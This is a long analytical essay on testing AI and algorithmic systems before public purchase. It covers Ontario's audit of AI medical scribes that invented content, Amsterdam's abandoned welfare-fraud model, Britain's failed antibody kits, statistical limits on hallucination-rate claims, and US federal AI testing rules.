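An AI scribe records a doctor's conversation with a patient, transcribes it, and drafts a clinical note covering what the patient described, what the doctor found and what should happen next. The doctor is supposed to correct the draft before adding it to the patient's record. Doctors have good reason to want this help. OntarioMD, which supports the province's doctors with digital tools, cites a 2023 survey in which family doctors spent an average of 19 hours a week, or 40% of their time, on administrative work.

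An error in a note can affect care long after the visit. Another doctor who reads "no masses found" will assume somebody examined the patient, and may not look again. A wrong drug name can end up in a repeat prescription. Omissions are harder to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. If the scribe leaves out a patient's mention of depression, the next doctor has no reason to ask about it.

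### Two recordings and 20 approvals

Ontario's health ministry started the AI scribe programme. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, drew up a list of approved vendors in consultation with the ministry, OntarioMD and Ontario Health. The list took effect on 27 April 2025. Doctors can choose a vendor from it or buy from another.

Bidding had two stages. Vendors first declared that their products met certain requirements, such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. Those that did so went on to a second stage, where they needed 371 of 530 marks (70%) from evaluators to pass.

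Only one of the 51 requirements in the second stage tested the notes themselves. Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran the recordings through their software and sent back the notes. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then checked them. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), a special report published on 12 May, gives the results for the 20 products that Supply Ontario later approved.

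| Fault in the notes | Products, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Invented content | 9 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one consultation | 17 |
| Missed some or all of those details in both consultations | 6 |
| No inaccuracy of any kind | 0 |

The invented content included referrals for therapy and orders for blood tests that nobody had mentioned. It also included a statement that no masses had been found, although the recordings contained no discussion of masses. The audit covers only approved products, so it does not show whether the rejected bidders' products wrote better or worse notes.

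### How the marks hid the errors

Evaluators had recorded these faults, but the accuracy of the notes counted for only 20 of the 530 marks. The audit's appendix lists the scoring criteria.

| Criterion | Maximum marks | Share of total | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls, including bias | 130 | 25% | 89 |
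| System security | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract unchanged | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as note templates | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 100% | 405 |

Vendors earned the marks for presence in Ontario through things like local ownership, partnerships and a head office in the province. Willingness to sign Supply Ontario's contract without changes was worth more than twice as many marks as the accuracy of a vendor's notes. The approved vendors averaged 60% on accuracy, below the 70% that Supply Ontario required for the overall score.

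No criterion had a minimum mark. A vendor that scored zero on accuracy, security and bias could have passed with 407 marks. A vendor with no presence in Ontario would have lost 159 marks, leaving exactly 371, the pass mark, so it would have needed full marks on everything else.

Suppose two vendors each get 257 marks, the average for approved vendors, on everything except accuracy and presence in Ontario. One writes perfect notes but earns about half the marks for local presence. The other gets no marks for accuracy but has the average approved vendor's local presence.

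| | Maximum | Accurate vendor | Inaccurate vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 80 | 136 |
| Everything else | 351 | 257 | 257 |
| Total | 530 | 357 | 393 |

The inaccurate vendor passes by 22 marks and the accurate one fails by 14.

The auditor general, Shelley Spence, advised Supply Ontario to give accuracy, security, privacy and bias more weight in future purchases and to set a minimum score for each. Supply Ontario refused to increase the weights, the only part of the five recommendations addressed to it that it rejected. It argued that the mandatory and scored requirements together already gave these criteria enough weight. That defence is weak because vendors only had to declare that they met the mandatory requirements.

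Still, the half that Supply Ontario accepted, minimum marks, matters more. If accuracy had been worth 40 marks instead of 20, the total would have been 550 and a 70% pass mark 385, so the inaccurate vendor would still have passed with 393. A minimum mark for accuracy would have stopped that vendor at any weighting. In its reply, Supply Ontario promises minimum marks in future AI purchases to emphasize security and privacy, but it does not mention accuracy.

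### What Supply Ontario took on trust

Most of the evidence on security was self-reported by vendors. Bidders had to supply security documents or say when they would have them. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors sent no outside audit report or security certificate, and five sent no assessment of security threats and privacy risks. All 20 declared that they had the necessary documents. Supply Ontario's page for buyers, *Tender-20123*, nevertheless lists at least one recognized security certificate as a requirement for vendors.

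Supply Ontario also accepted the vendors' word that they kept patient data in Canada. It asked them to describe their safeguards against bias but not to send test results, although a scribe may mishear patients with some accents. All its current scribe contracts now require yearly outside security reports, and it has agreed to require evidence of bias testing in future.

Even the accuracy test depended on the vendors' honesty. The vendors produced the notes with no evaluator watching and signed a statement that they had not edited them. A vendor could have processed a recording several times and sent the best result, or corrected a note by hand. The audit found no evidence that any vendor did this, but either would have made the product look more accurate than it was. Supply Ontario agreed to consider live demonstrations next time. These would help only if the vendor had not heard the conversation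 beforehand, since live demonstrations can also mislead, as those by Theranos did.

Doctors could not see any of this from the list. OntarioMD, which had supplied some of the evaluators, told them that the list "removes the guesswork" in choosing a scribe. Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two Toronto family doctors who use scribes, argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that the reliance on vendors' own statements was a more important finding than the invented content. They want Supply Ontario to change its methods before bidding begins on its next big health purchase, a medical record system for the whole province.

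A month after the audit, journalists found another sign that nobody had looked closely at the vendors. In *How an approved medical transcription tool is linked to an AI-generated news website*, Giancola and Vescera report that the website of one approved scribe, ADGScribe, carried praise from two doctors whom they could not find in any Canadian register. The doctors' photographs appeared elsewhere online under other names, and the company did not answer the journalists' questions. Fake testimonials would not show that ADGScribe's notes are inaccurate, but a buyer could have checked the names in an afternoon.

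### What two consultations can show

If errors in different notes are independent, a scribe that makes errors in 10% of its notes would get two notes right 81% of the time, and one that makes errors in half of them would do so 25% of the time. A perfect result from one vendor would therefore have been weak evidence that its scribe was accurate, and proving that errors are rare takes hundreds of notes. Two recordings are also too few to rank 20 products or to test how they handle a noisy room, an unfamiliar accent or a patient with six complaints.

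Failures are more informative, because a product that writes down the wrong drug in a simulated consultation can do the same in a real one. It is also unlikely that all 20 products would fail at least once by chance unless the error rate were very high. If each note had a 31% chance of containing an error, the probability would be about three in a million. For that probability to reach one in two, each note's chance of containing an error would have to be about 82%.

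That 82% is not an estimate of how often scribes fail, because the evaluators tested every product on the same two recorded conversations, and a single passage that is hard to summarize can cause errors in most of them. Seventeen of the 20 products missed mental-health details, which suggests that the recordings contained such a passage. The evaluators may also have counted small faults.

The test is also old. *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026) quotes Henry Li, an emergency doctor in Edmonton, who points out that it took place in 2024 and that AI models have since become much more accurate. However, tests of recent products still find errors in a large share of notes.

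The 31% figure comes from *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, most of them in August 2026. AI models searched the 565 resulting notes for errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each one. The panel upheld 618 of 5,898 suspected errors, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one upheld error. Two clinicians separately checked samples and agreed with 32 of the 33 findings they saw.

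Some notes described physical examinations during telephone consultations. One listed a heart test as done when the patient still had to book it. Another recorded an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain, although the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible. That error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. The scribes had no access to patient records, and access might have prevented some of the invented names and dates. Excluding invented names and dates, 24.8% of notes had an error.

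Fox and colleagues also found that between 28% and 97% of the notes in a sample contained an error, depending on how strict a standard of proof they applied. Ontario's finding that all 20 products were faulty is therefore compatible with theirs, and a vendor's error rate means little unless the buyer knows how the vendor counted errors.

The baseline for an AI scribe is the note a doctor would have written without it. In a comparison by one vendor, cited by Fox and colleagues, reviewers found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes. Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for American veterans, gave recordings of five primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters who did not know who had written each note scored the human notes higher in every case, according to UW Medicine. But the clinicians only had to listen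 and write, while a doctor in a real visit also has to examine and talk to the patient.

### Whether doctors catch the errors

Ontario's main defence was that medical practitioners would always review the notes before making a decision. Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, made this argument and also said that the errors had arisen only in testing, CJME reported. But tests are meant to show how a product will behave in use, and by then doctors had been able to buy these products from the list for a year. The health ministry told Giancola and Vescera that roughly 5,000 doctors were using scribes and that it knew of no reports of harm to patients.

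OntarioMD had issued guidelines on reviewing notes, but the software did not require doctors to confirm that they had reviewed them. Supply Ontario agreed to find out whether future products could require this confirmation. A compulsory tick box would record only a doctor's claim to have read the note, because a busy doctor could tick it without reading.

Human review removes many errors. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in health care, cites a study in which 63.6% of notes produced by speech recognition contained a clinically significant error before human review and 7.8% did afterwards. Doctors also catch mistakes made by AI scribes. Nihal Haque, a Toronto geriatrician, told Glauser that his scribe once wrote that a patient who had two alcoholic drinks a week did not drink, and that he corrected the note.

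There is less direct evidence on AI drafts. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six doctors finished notes that an AI system had drafted. One of the 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five doctors deleted this, but the least experienced left it in. With one error and six doctors, the share of doctors who would miss an invented detail like this could be from 3% to 56%.

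Omissions are probably harder to catch, because the doctor has to remember what is missing. At the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in 2024 and graded 356 of them. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 80% had no significant errors, but that a few could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One note wrongly recorded that a patient had diabetes, and another included an instruction to start taking aspirin that no doctor had prescribed (Bala, 2026, *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*). The most common fault was accidental omission, in 18% of notes, counting only the omissions the doctors noticed. Fox and colleagues found that AI models asked to check notes did little better than chance at spotting missing content.

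Careful review also uses up the time that scribes are meant to save. In a small randomized trial at Kyoto University Hospital, *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, doctors who edited AI drafts finished discharge summaries an average of 59 seconds faster than those who wrote from scratch, a difference that could be due to chance, and they took longer on referrals. Crawford said that Ontario's doctors were saving five to seven hours a week. Glauser cites a study of five American academic medical centres in which scribes saved 16 minutes of documentation for every eight hours of patient care, or about 80 minutes in a 40-hour week. Doctors who do save five hours or more may have written much longer notes by hand than the Americans did, or may be checking the drafts less carefully.

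The lack of reported harm is weak evidence of safety. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied a large American hospital system where doctors could send comments from inside the scribe app. The 470 doctors used it in 50,123 visits, but 415 of them never sent a written comment, and one sent 151 of the 467 received. Many of the comments described safety problems, most often wrong drug names, doses or instructions. Dai and colleagues point out that doctors may correct an error without reporting it. Patients are even less likely to report one, since few read their notes and a missing line is hard to notice. Supply Ontario also expects scribes to delete their notes and related personal information once the doctor has filed the final version, which protects privacy but presumably leaves investigators without a recording to compare with the note.

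Suppose 5,000 doctors each use a scribe for 20 visits a day, 31% of the drafts contain an error, and review removes errors as well as it did in the speech recognition study. By this rough estimate, nearly 4,000 faulty notes a day would still enter patients' records. Most would do no harm, and the few that did would be hard to trace to the scribe, so the errors could go unreported.

The audit cited Britain as an example because in April 2025 its health service told hospitals and doctors to use only scribes registered as medical devices. Fox and colleagues report that Britain's regulator has since decided that a scribe that summarizes a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device. Britain therefore now also relies on the doctor's review, but its health service requires organizations that adopt a scribe to get the scribe's error rate from the supplier and to keep auditing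 their own notes.

Ontario's approved list has grown to 29 vendors. France Gélinas, the opposition's health critic, wants the province to start the purchase again and make every vendor reapply. Pettigrew and Longhurst (2026), in *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care*, argue that a doctor's review does not guarantee accuracy and that patients should refuse the technology. Neither the province's test nor the audit measured how many errors remain after doctors have signed the notes. To find out, Ontario could keep recordings of a few hundred patients' visits, with their permission, and have clinicians who were not present compare them with the signed notes.

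## Two systems stopped by a test: Amsterdam's welfare fraud model and Britain's antibody kits

Ontario's evaluators found errors in the notes of all 20 products that the province went on to approve. Amsterdam and the British government also got bad test results, but they acted on them. Amsterdam abandoned a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation, and Britain never released the home antibody kits it had bought in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic.

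### How Smart Check chose applications

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and passes doubtful ones to investigators. The investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant and make unannounced home visits, and more than half of their investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's initial check. Officials wanted it to send fewer people to investigators and to be right about them more often. They forecast savings of €2.4 million a year, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

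Amsterdam had reason to be careful. The Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, mostly migrants or children of migrants, of childcare benefit fraud after using an algorithm to draw up risk profiles. It resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, part of an investigation with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, describes the model as an "explainable boosting machine". This type of model scores each characteristic separately and adds up the results, so staff can see what raised an applicant's score. It used 15 characteristics, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided stand-ins for them such as postal codes. Any application that scored above 0.56 went for investigation.

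Amsterdam trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so the model could learn any prejudice that had affected caseworkers' choices. The city also admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases carried that label, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of beneficiaries. A model trained on such a sample tends to flag too many ordinary applications.

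### Four ways to measure fairness

Lighthouse Reports compared how the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| All applicants who were wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants with nothing wrong who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on three measures and against Dutch applicants on the second. Arithmetic links the four:

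share wrongly flagged = share flagged × share of flags that were wrong = share with nothing wrong × share of those who were flagged.

Dividing 0.137 by 0.259 gives 53% as the share of Dutch applicants with nothing wrong with their applications, compared with 40% for non-Dutch applicants. Because these shares differ, no model that makes false accusations can have equal results for both groups on all four measures.

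The city chose to equalize the third measure, so that needless investigations would burden each group equally. But if the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group, a Dutch applicant with nothing wrong would have a 28% chance of being flagged, and a non-Dutch one a 37% chance. The difference between 53% and 40% also depends on caseworkers' judgements, so some of it may reflect prejudice.

### Checks before the pilot

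The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors as a baseline and found that they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

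To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the past cases it was trained on. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants with real problems and more to those with none, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This weakened the link the model had learned between problems and characteristics common among non-Western applicants. Western and non-Western applicants then had almost the same share of false flags, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the correction covered only nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that it widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined.

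Amsterdam reported the model as a success in the Algorithm Register, a public register of government algorithms. According to the entry, *Researchworthiness*, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff did. The entry, last changed in September 2025, still contains both claims, although it lists the model as out of use.

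The Amsterdam Personal Data Commission, the consultancy Deloitte and the city's own data protection officer approved the plan. City staff first presented it to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, in autumn 2021. The council's comments led them to cut the number of variables and stop using age, but in March 2022 it called for the experiment to end. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was "disproportionate".

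Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model corrected for nationality could still be unfair to migrant women, or to those in certain postal codes. The city went ahead, and elected council members heard about the project only in the month the pilot was due to start.

### The pilot in 2023

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 real applications over a few months in mid-2023 (April to July according to the register, June to August according to Lighthouse Reports). Smart Check flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and it was no better at finding the applications that needed investigating. Lighthouse Reports thinks the 0.56 threshold, which would have been easy to raise, was too low. That explanation fits the unusual training data.

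The bias was harder to fix because it had reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. With so few applications, some of this could be chance. For example, if the model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

It is also unclear whether the model was less fair than the caseworkers during the pilot. Pulitzer Center's article says a human reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, which left the city with no comparison from the same months. The evidence of bias is therefore weaker than the reversal suggests. But the city had argued that Smart Check would outperform caseworkers, and the pilot gave no sign that it did.

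Outsiders could check these results only indirectly because privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that reporters sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier figures, but the conclusions stayed the same.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, though he accepted that the city could not "definitely" say it did not discriminate. At the end of November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, told the council that he had stopped the pilot. He later said that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been very hard to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticized him.

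### Two million kits bought on paper evidence

In March 2020 almost every government wanted a test for antibodies, the proteins the immune system makes to fight an infection. Officials hoped that people who had recovered from COVID-19 were immune and could safely go back to work. The user of a home kit puts a drop of blood on a strip coated with parts of the virus. Any matching antibodies stick to the strip, and a line appears.

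Two Chinese companies, AllTest and Wondfo, offered Britain two million kits for at least $20 million, paid in advance. Gulf News' *UK paid $20m for Chinese COVID-19 tests. They didn't work*, a reprint of a New York Times report, says that health officials reviewed the specifications on paper while diplomats checked that the companies existed. Sellers typically wanted an answer within as little as 24 hours. It is unclear how many kits came from these two companies, because the same report later attributes 1.5 million of them to "other sources".

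Prime Minister Boris Johnson called the kits a potential "total game changer". On 25 March Sharon Peacock, a senior public health official, told MPs that "testing the test is a small matter" and that she expected the testing to be finished that week. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, was more careful. According to a transcript published by UK Parliament, he said the kits could go out quickly if they worked, but only after evaluators had measured their sensitivity and specificity.

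### What the Oxford laboratory found

The Oxford researchers tested the kits on blood samples for which they already knew the correct result. Some came from people who had recovered from COVID-19, and others were donated before the epidemic and so could not contain antibodies to the new virus. Bell (2020) reported in *Trouble in testing land* on 5 April that the kits missed many real cases and gave false positives. None of the kits tested met the standard agreed with the medicines regulator, the MHRA.

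*Antibody testing for COVID-19* (Adams, Ainsworth and colleagues, 2020) later gave figures for nine kits that the health department had shortlisted. The study used samples from 40 people who had tested positive for the virus and 142 samples from before the pandemic, but did not test every kit on every sample.

| | Nine kits | Laboratory antibody test |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all infected people | 55–70% | 85% |
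| Sensitivity, at least 10 days after symptoms began | 61–88% | 100% |
| Specificity | 95–100% | 100% |

The first row understates the kits' performance, because some patients gave blood before they had made detectable antibodies. In the second row, which is closer to the planned use, the best kit found 88% of cases, but with so few samples its true sensitivity could have been anywhere from 68% to 97%. One or two of the kits might therefore have been quite good at detecting past infection.

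A false positive was the more dangerous error because it could send someone who was not immune back to work. The MHRA required a specificity of at least 98%. Adams and colleagues calculated that if 5% of the population had been infected, 35% of positive results would be wrong even from a kit with 98% specificity and 70% sensitivity. The kit with the highest sensitivity in the first row had the lowest specificity, 95%, and 58% of its positive results would have been wrong at the same base rate.

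### The makers' reply

Wondfo replied on 21 April that, according to its manual, the test was for professional use only, not for use at home. AllTest also said that only professionals should use its test. These statements show that Britain had bought the kits for a purpose their makers did not support, though they don't show that the kits were accurate. Anyone who read the manual before paying could have learned of the restriction.

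Wondfo also disputed the $20 million figure and said that its kits had nothing to do with Bell's findings. The kits had arrived on 3 and 5 April, and the government had sent them for review on 7 April. The next day John Newton, who was helping to run the testing programme, told the Science and Technology Committee that evaluators had tested all the kits supplied and that none was good enough. Either the evaluators had tested Wondfo's kits within a day or his answer did not cover them. On 29 April Hall (2020), the department's director of COVID-19 testing strategy, wrote to the committee that no test the government had ordered met the standard.

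Readers of the published results cannot match a sensitivity figure to AllTest or Wondfo, because the manufacturers did not let the researchers name their products. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called this regrettable, since it made it hard to tell whether any of the nine would be useful for population surveys.

### What the tests cost and what they prevented

Amsterdam estimated that it had spent €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The estimate covers development as well as testing and is approximate because existing staff did much of the work. The forecast savings of €2.4 million a year were never realistic, since they depended on the model outperforming caseworkers. At the pilot's pace, the model would have processed roughly 5,000 to 6,000 applications a year.

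Britain's bill was larger, but little of it was for evaluating the kits. Adams and colleagues' comparison used fewer than 1,000 of them. The government had ordered about £92 million of antibody tests and, by Hall's account, had cancelled about £70 million of those orders at no cost, leaving about £22 million in dispute. Privacy International's *UK government focus on antibody testing brings opportunity costs* puts the advance payment to the two Chinese companies at £16 million.

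Hall defended paying for kits before testing them. The department ordered kits only when it could not get samples alone, and then it ordered the minimum quantity, so that it would not find a good test and then be unable to buy it. That was a reasonable risk in a seller's market, provided the kits stayed in storage until the results came in. Promising them to the public before then was harder to defend.

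Releasing the kits could have done far more damage. If two million people had each used a kit with 98% specificity, and 5% of them had been infected, about 38,000 would have been wrongly told that they had antibodies. Smout reported for Reuters that Matt Hancock, the health secretary, wanted to buy 17.5 million kits if they worked. At that scale, about 330,000 people would have been misled. Most would probably have come to no harm, but some would have taken risks with a deadly virus because of a faulty result.

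### Who could say no

Groot Wassink had the power to stop Smart Check and had not built it. He also answered to a council that remembered the childcare scandal, so a bad launch would have hurt him more than a cancelled project. The city's executive was already planning to make this kind of veto routine. The month before, the executive had promised in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a reply to the local audit office, that staff would submit high-risk algorithms to the executive for approval.

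Britain's health department both bought the kits and decided whether to release them, and it had strong political reasons to release them. But Vallance had said in public that they must pass a test first, the regulator had helped to set the standard, and Bell published the failure within days of the kits' arrival. If the department had ignored the result, Parliament would have known. Robodebt's pilot results, by contrast, stayed inside the Australian department.

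Publicity seems to have mattered, because the same department handled a later test differently. In October 2020 it confirmed a £75 million contract for one million British-made AbC-19 antibody tests. Leaked emails described by Chemistry World suggest that it already knew of less favourable accuracy findings by Public Health England, a government agency, and chose not to reveal them. The tests were for population surveys, where errors matter less than they do for someone deciding whether to go to work. The department later cancelled its orders, according to The BMJ's *Covid-19*. Campaigners challenged the contract in the High Court and lost in October 2022, according to an update to Good Law Project's *Abingdon Health* (2020).

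### The objection that accuracy cannot answer

Some critics of Smart Check would have opposed it even if it had worked. De Zwart thinks it is illegitimate to use past data to judge "future behavior of your citizens that fundamentally you cannot predict". That describes Smart Check poorly, because the model looked for errors in applications people had already submitted. The Participation Council's objection is stronger, because even an accurate model would score every applicant to find a small minority. Whether that is acceptable is a political question that no pilot can answer. A city that starts with a pilot may also spend years on the technical questions before its elected council debates the political one, as Amsterdam did.

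The first check had no consequences for applicants, but in the pilot a false flag could lead to a real investigation if an employee decided the application deserved one.

The process remained unfair after Amsterdam stopped Smart Check. Applications went back to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, said abandoning it meant choosing a biased process. Amsterdam promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

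## Testing a system before buying it

Britain tested its antibody kits after paying for them because sellers in March 2020 would not wait. Most buyers don't face that pressure and can test before they sign, while the seller still wants the contract and so has a reason to cooperate.

### A procedure for the buyer

The buyer starts by rewriting each of the seller's claims as a statement that a test could prove wrong. A promise that a weapon scanner ignores harmless belongings might become "At the setting our school will use, the scanner stops no more than 5% of students who carry a laptop and no weapon." The statement includes the setting because performance can depend on it. Evolv's scanner let people through quickly at one sensitivity and caught more knives at another.

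The buyer then chooses a baseline and measures it in the same test. For a scanner, the baseline might be an ordinary metal detector. For a crime forecast, it might be a list of the blocks with the most crime in the past year, which costs nothing to produce.

The buyer should test the system on cases that the seller has never seen, drawn from the buyer's own people, places or records. A seller who has the cases in advance can tune the product to them or correct bad results by hand before returning them. The buyer should therefore run the software itself, and the staff who decide the right answers should do so before seeing its output. If privacy law stops the buyer from sending records to the seller, the seller can install the software on the buyer's computers.

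Before anyone sees a result, the buyer should write down how many cases it will check and what score counts as a pass. Otherwise, officials who have spent months on a purchase will be tempted to accept whatever the product scored. Each essential property needs its own minimum score, since a vendor in Ontario could have scored zero for accuracy and still won approval.

A product that passes goes on to a silent pilot on live cases, as hospitals did with Epic's newer sepsis model. Amsterdam's pilot was not silent, because a false flag could lead to a real investigation. A silent pilot shows whether the system works on current cases, but not whether staff will use the output sensibly or whether anyone will be better off. To learn that, the buyer can introduce the system in some randomly chosen offices or wards and compare them with the rest.

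The contract should let the buyer repeat the test at any time, publish the results, and end it without penalty if the system falls below the pass mark. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, describe how to turn a principle into contract terms. For example, the principle that people should stay in control becomes a requirement that staff can override every recommendation. The contract requires the vendor to log both the recommendation and the final decision, and the buyer has ordinary users try overrides in realistic scenarios before accepting the system. The paper also suggests that buyers reserve the right to approve updates to the model. Abbasi and colleagues have not tried their scheme on a real purchase.

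Rights over the system matter because a buyer may be unable to repair it later from the outside. Colleges buy software that predicts which students will drop out, and vendors usually let them see only the scores. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) simulated this situation with 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. They tried six published methods for making such predictions fairer without changing the underlying model. The methods moved errors from one group of students to another but did not consistently reduce them. Two of the methods, as the researchers had set them up, treated small groups as disadvantaged and so favoured groups that were already better off. The study covers one college and a research model, so the same methods might do better elsewhere. Testing for unequal errors before signing would still let a college avoid the risk of relying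 on them.

### The rule of three and a claim of one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that used generative AI to summarize patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, meaning that its summaries almost never contained a dangerous invention. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the company. His office said that at least four major Texas hospitals had been giving Pieces patient data, and that the advertised figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces said it had represented its error rate accurately. It paid no penalty, but agreed that for any such figure in its marketing, it would either disclose how it calculated the figure or have an independent auditor substantiate it.

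A hospital could not have verified the advertised rate. Suppose its staff check n summaries and find no severe error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a system makes no errors in n test cases, the test shows only, with 95% confidence, that its error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from setting the probability of seeing no errors, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 5% and solving for the error rate p, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To support a rate of severe errors below one in 100,000, a hospital would need to review about 300,000 summaries without finding one. At five minutes each, the review would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of work for one clinician. If reviewers noticed only 80% of severe errors, the hospital would need 375,000 summaries.

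Even a product that met its advertised rate of exactly one severe error per 100,000 summaries would have a 95% chance of failing, because a single severe error in 300,000 summaries fails the test. To pass three times out of four, its error rate would have to be about a tenth of the advertised rate.

No realistic amount of checking could have confirmed the claim, but 250 hours could have cast serious doubt on it. If the true rate were one in 1,000, a hospital that checked 3,000 summaries in that time would have a 95% chance of finding a severe error. If the advertised rate were true, the chance would be only 3%. A buyer given a number like this should ask how many cases the seller checked, who checked them, and what counted as severe.

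Few hospitals need proof that a product makes only one severe error per 100,000 summaries. They need to know that its summaries are at least as safe as the ones doctors write now, and they can set the pass mark accordingly. Suppose a hospital will accept no more than one severe error per 1,000 summaries. Requiring no severe errors in 3,000 summaries keeps out bad products, but it also rejects many good ones. If the hospital checks more summaries, it can allow a few errors and still have only about a 5% chance of accepting a product with an error rate of one in 1,000.

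| Severe errors allowed | Summaries to check | Hours at five minutes each | Chance that a product with one error in 5,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 250 | 55% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 396 | 75% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 525 | 87% |
| 3 | 7,800 | 650 | 93% |

The hospital has to choose a row before the test starts. Otherwise it can keep adding summaries until the product passes.

### What American federal agencies must test

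In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, issued a memorandum on how agencies use AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI used for crime forecasting, weapon detection, medical diagnosis or benefit fraud detection is high-impact. Agencies must test such systems before using them, in a way that reflects the results expected in practice, and must compare the expected benefits with those of existing methods. Someone in the agency who did not help to develop the system must review this assessment.

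These rules are close to the procedure above, except that the agency does its own testing and need not publish the results. If it cannot access a vendor's model, it may send the vendor test data and accept the results the vendor returns. Ontario did this with its AI note-takers and could not tell whether a vendor had corrected the notes before returning them.

The other memorandum, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), tells agencies buying AI to seek demonstrations and tests in conditions close to real use, but only "where practicable". It does not apply to AI built into common commercial products such as word processors, AI that contractors happen to use in their work, or national security systems.

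Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to make their high-impact AI systems comply with the rules or stop using them. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for its 90 high-impact uses, which include help with reading colonoscopy and breast exam results, and had withdrawn four others from use. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither posted an update nor replied. Homeland Security uses a face-matching app, Mobile Fortify, to identify people during law enforcement operations.

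An agency can also avoid the test by deciding that a system is not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system, and the Department of Energy did the same for two Microsoft assistants. These changes may well be right, since an assistant that drafts emails seldom makes decisions that affect anyone's rights. Hiring software is a harder case. OMB lists pre-employment screening among the presumed high-impact uses, but FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category. The classification depends on whether a score is a "principal basis" for a decision or only supports it, and a manager with 500 applications may read only those the software ranks highest.

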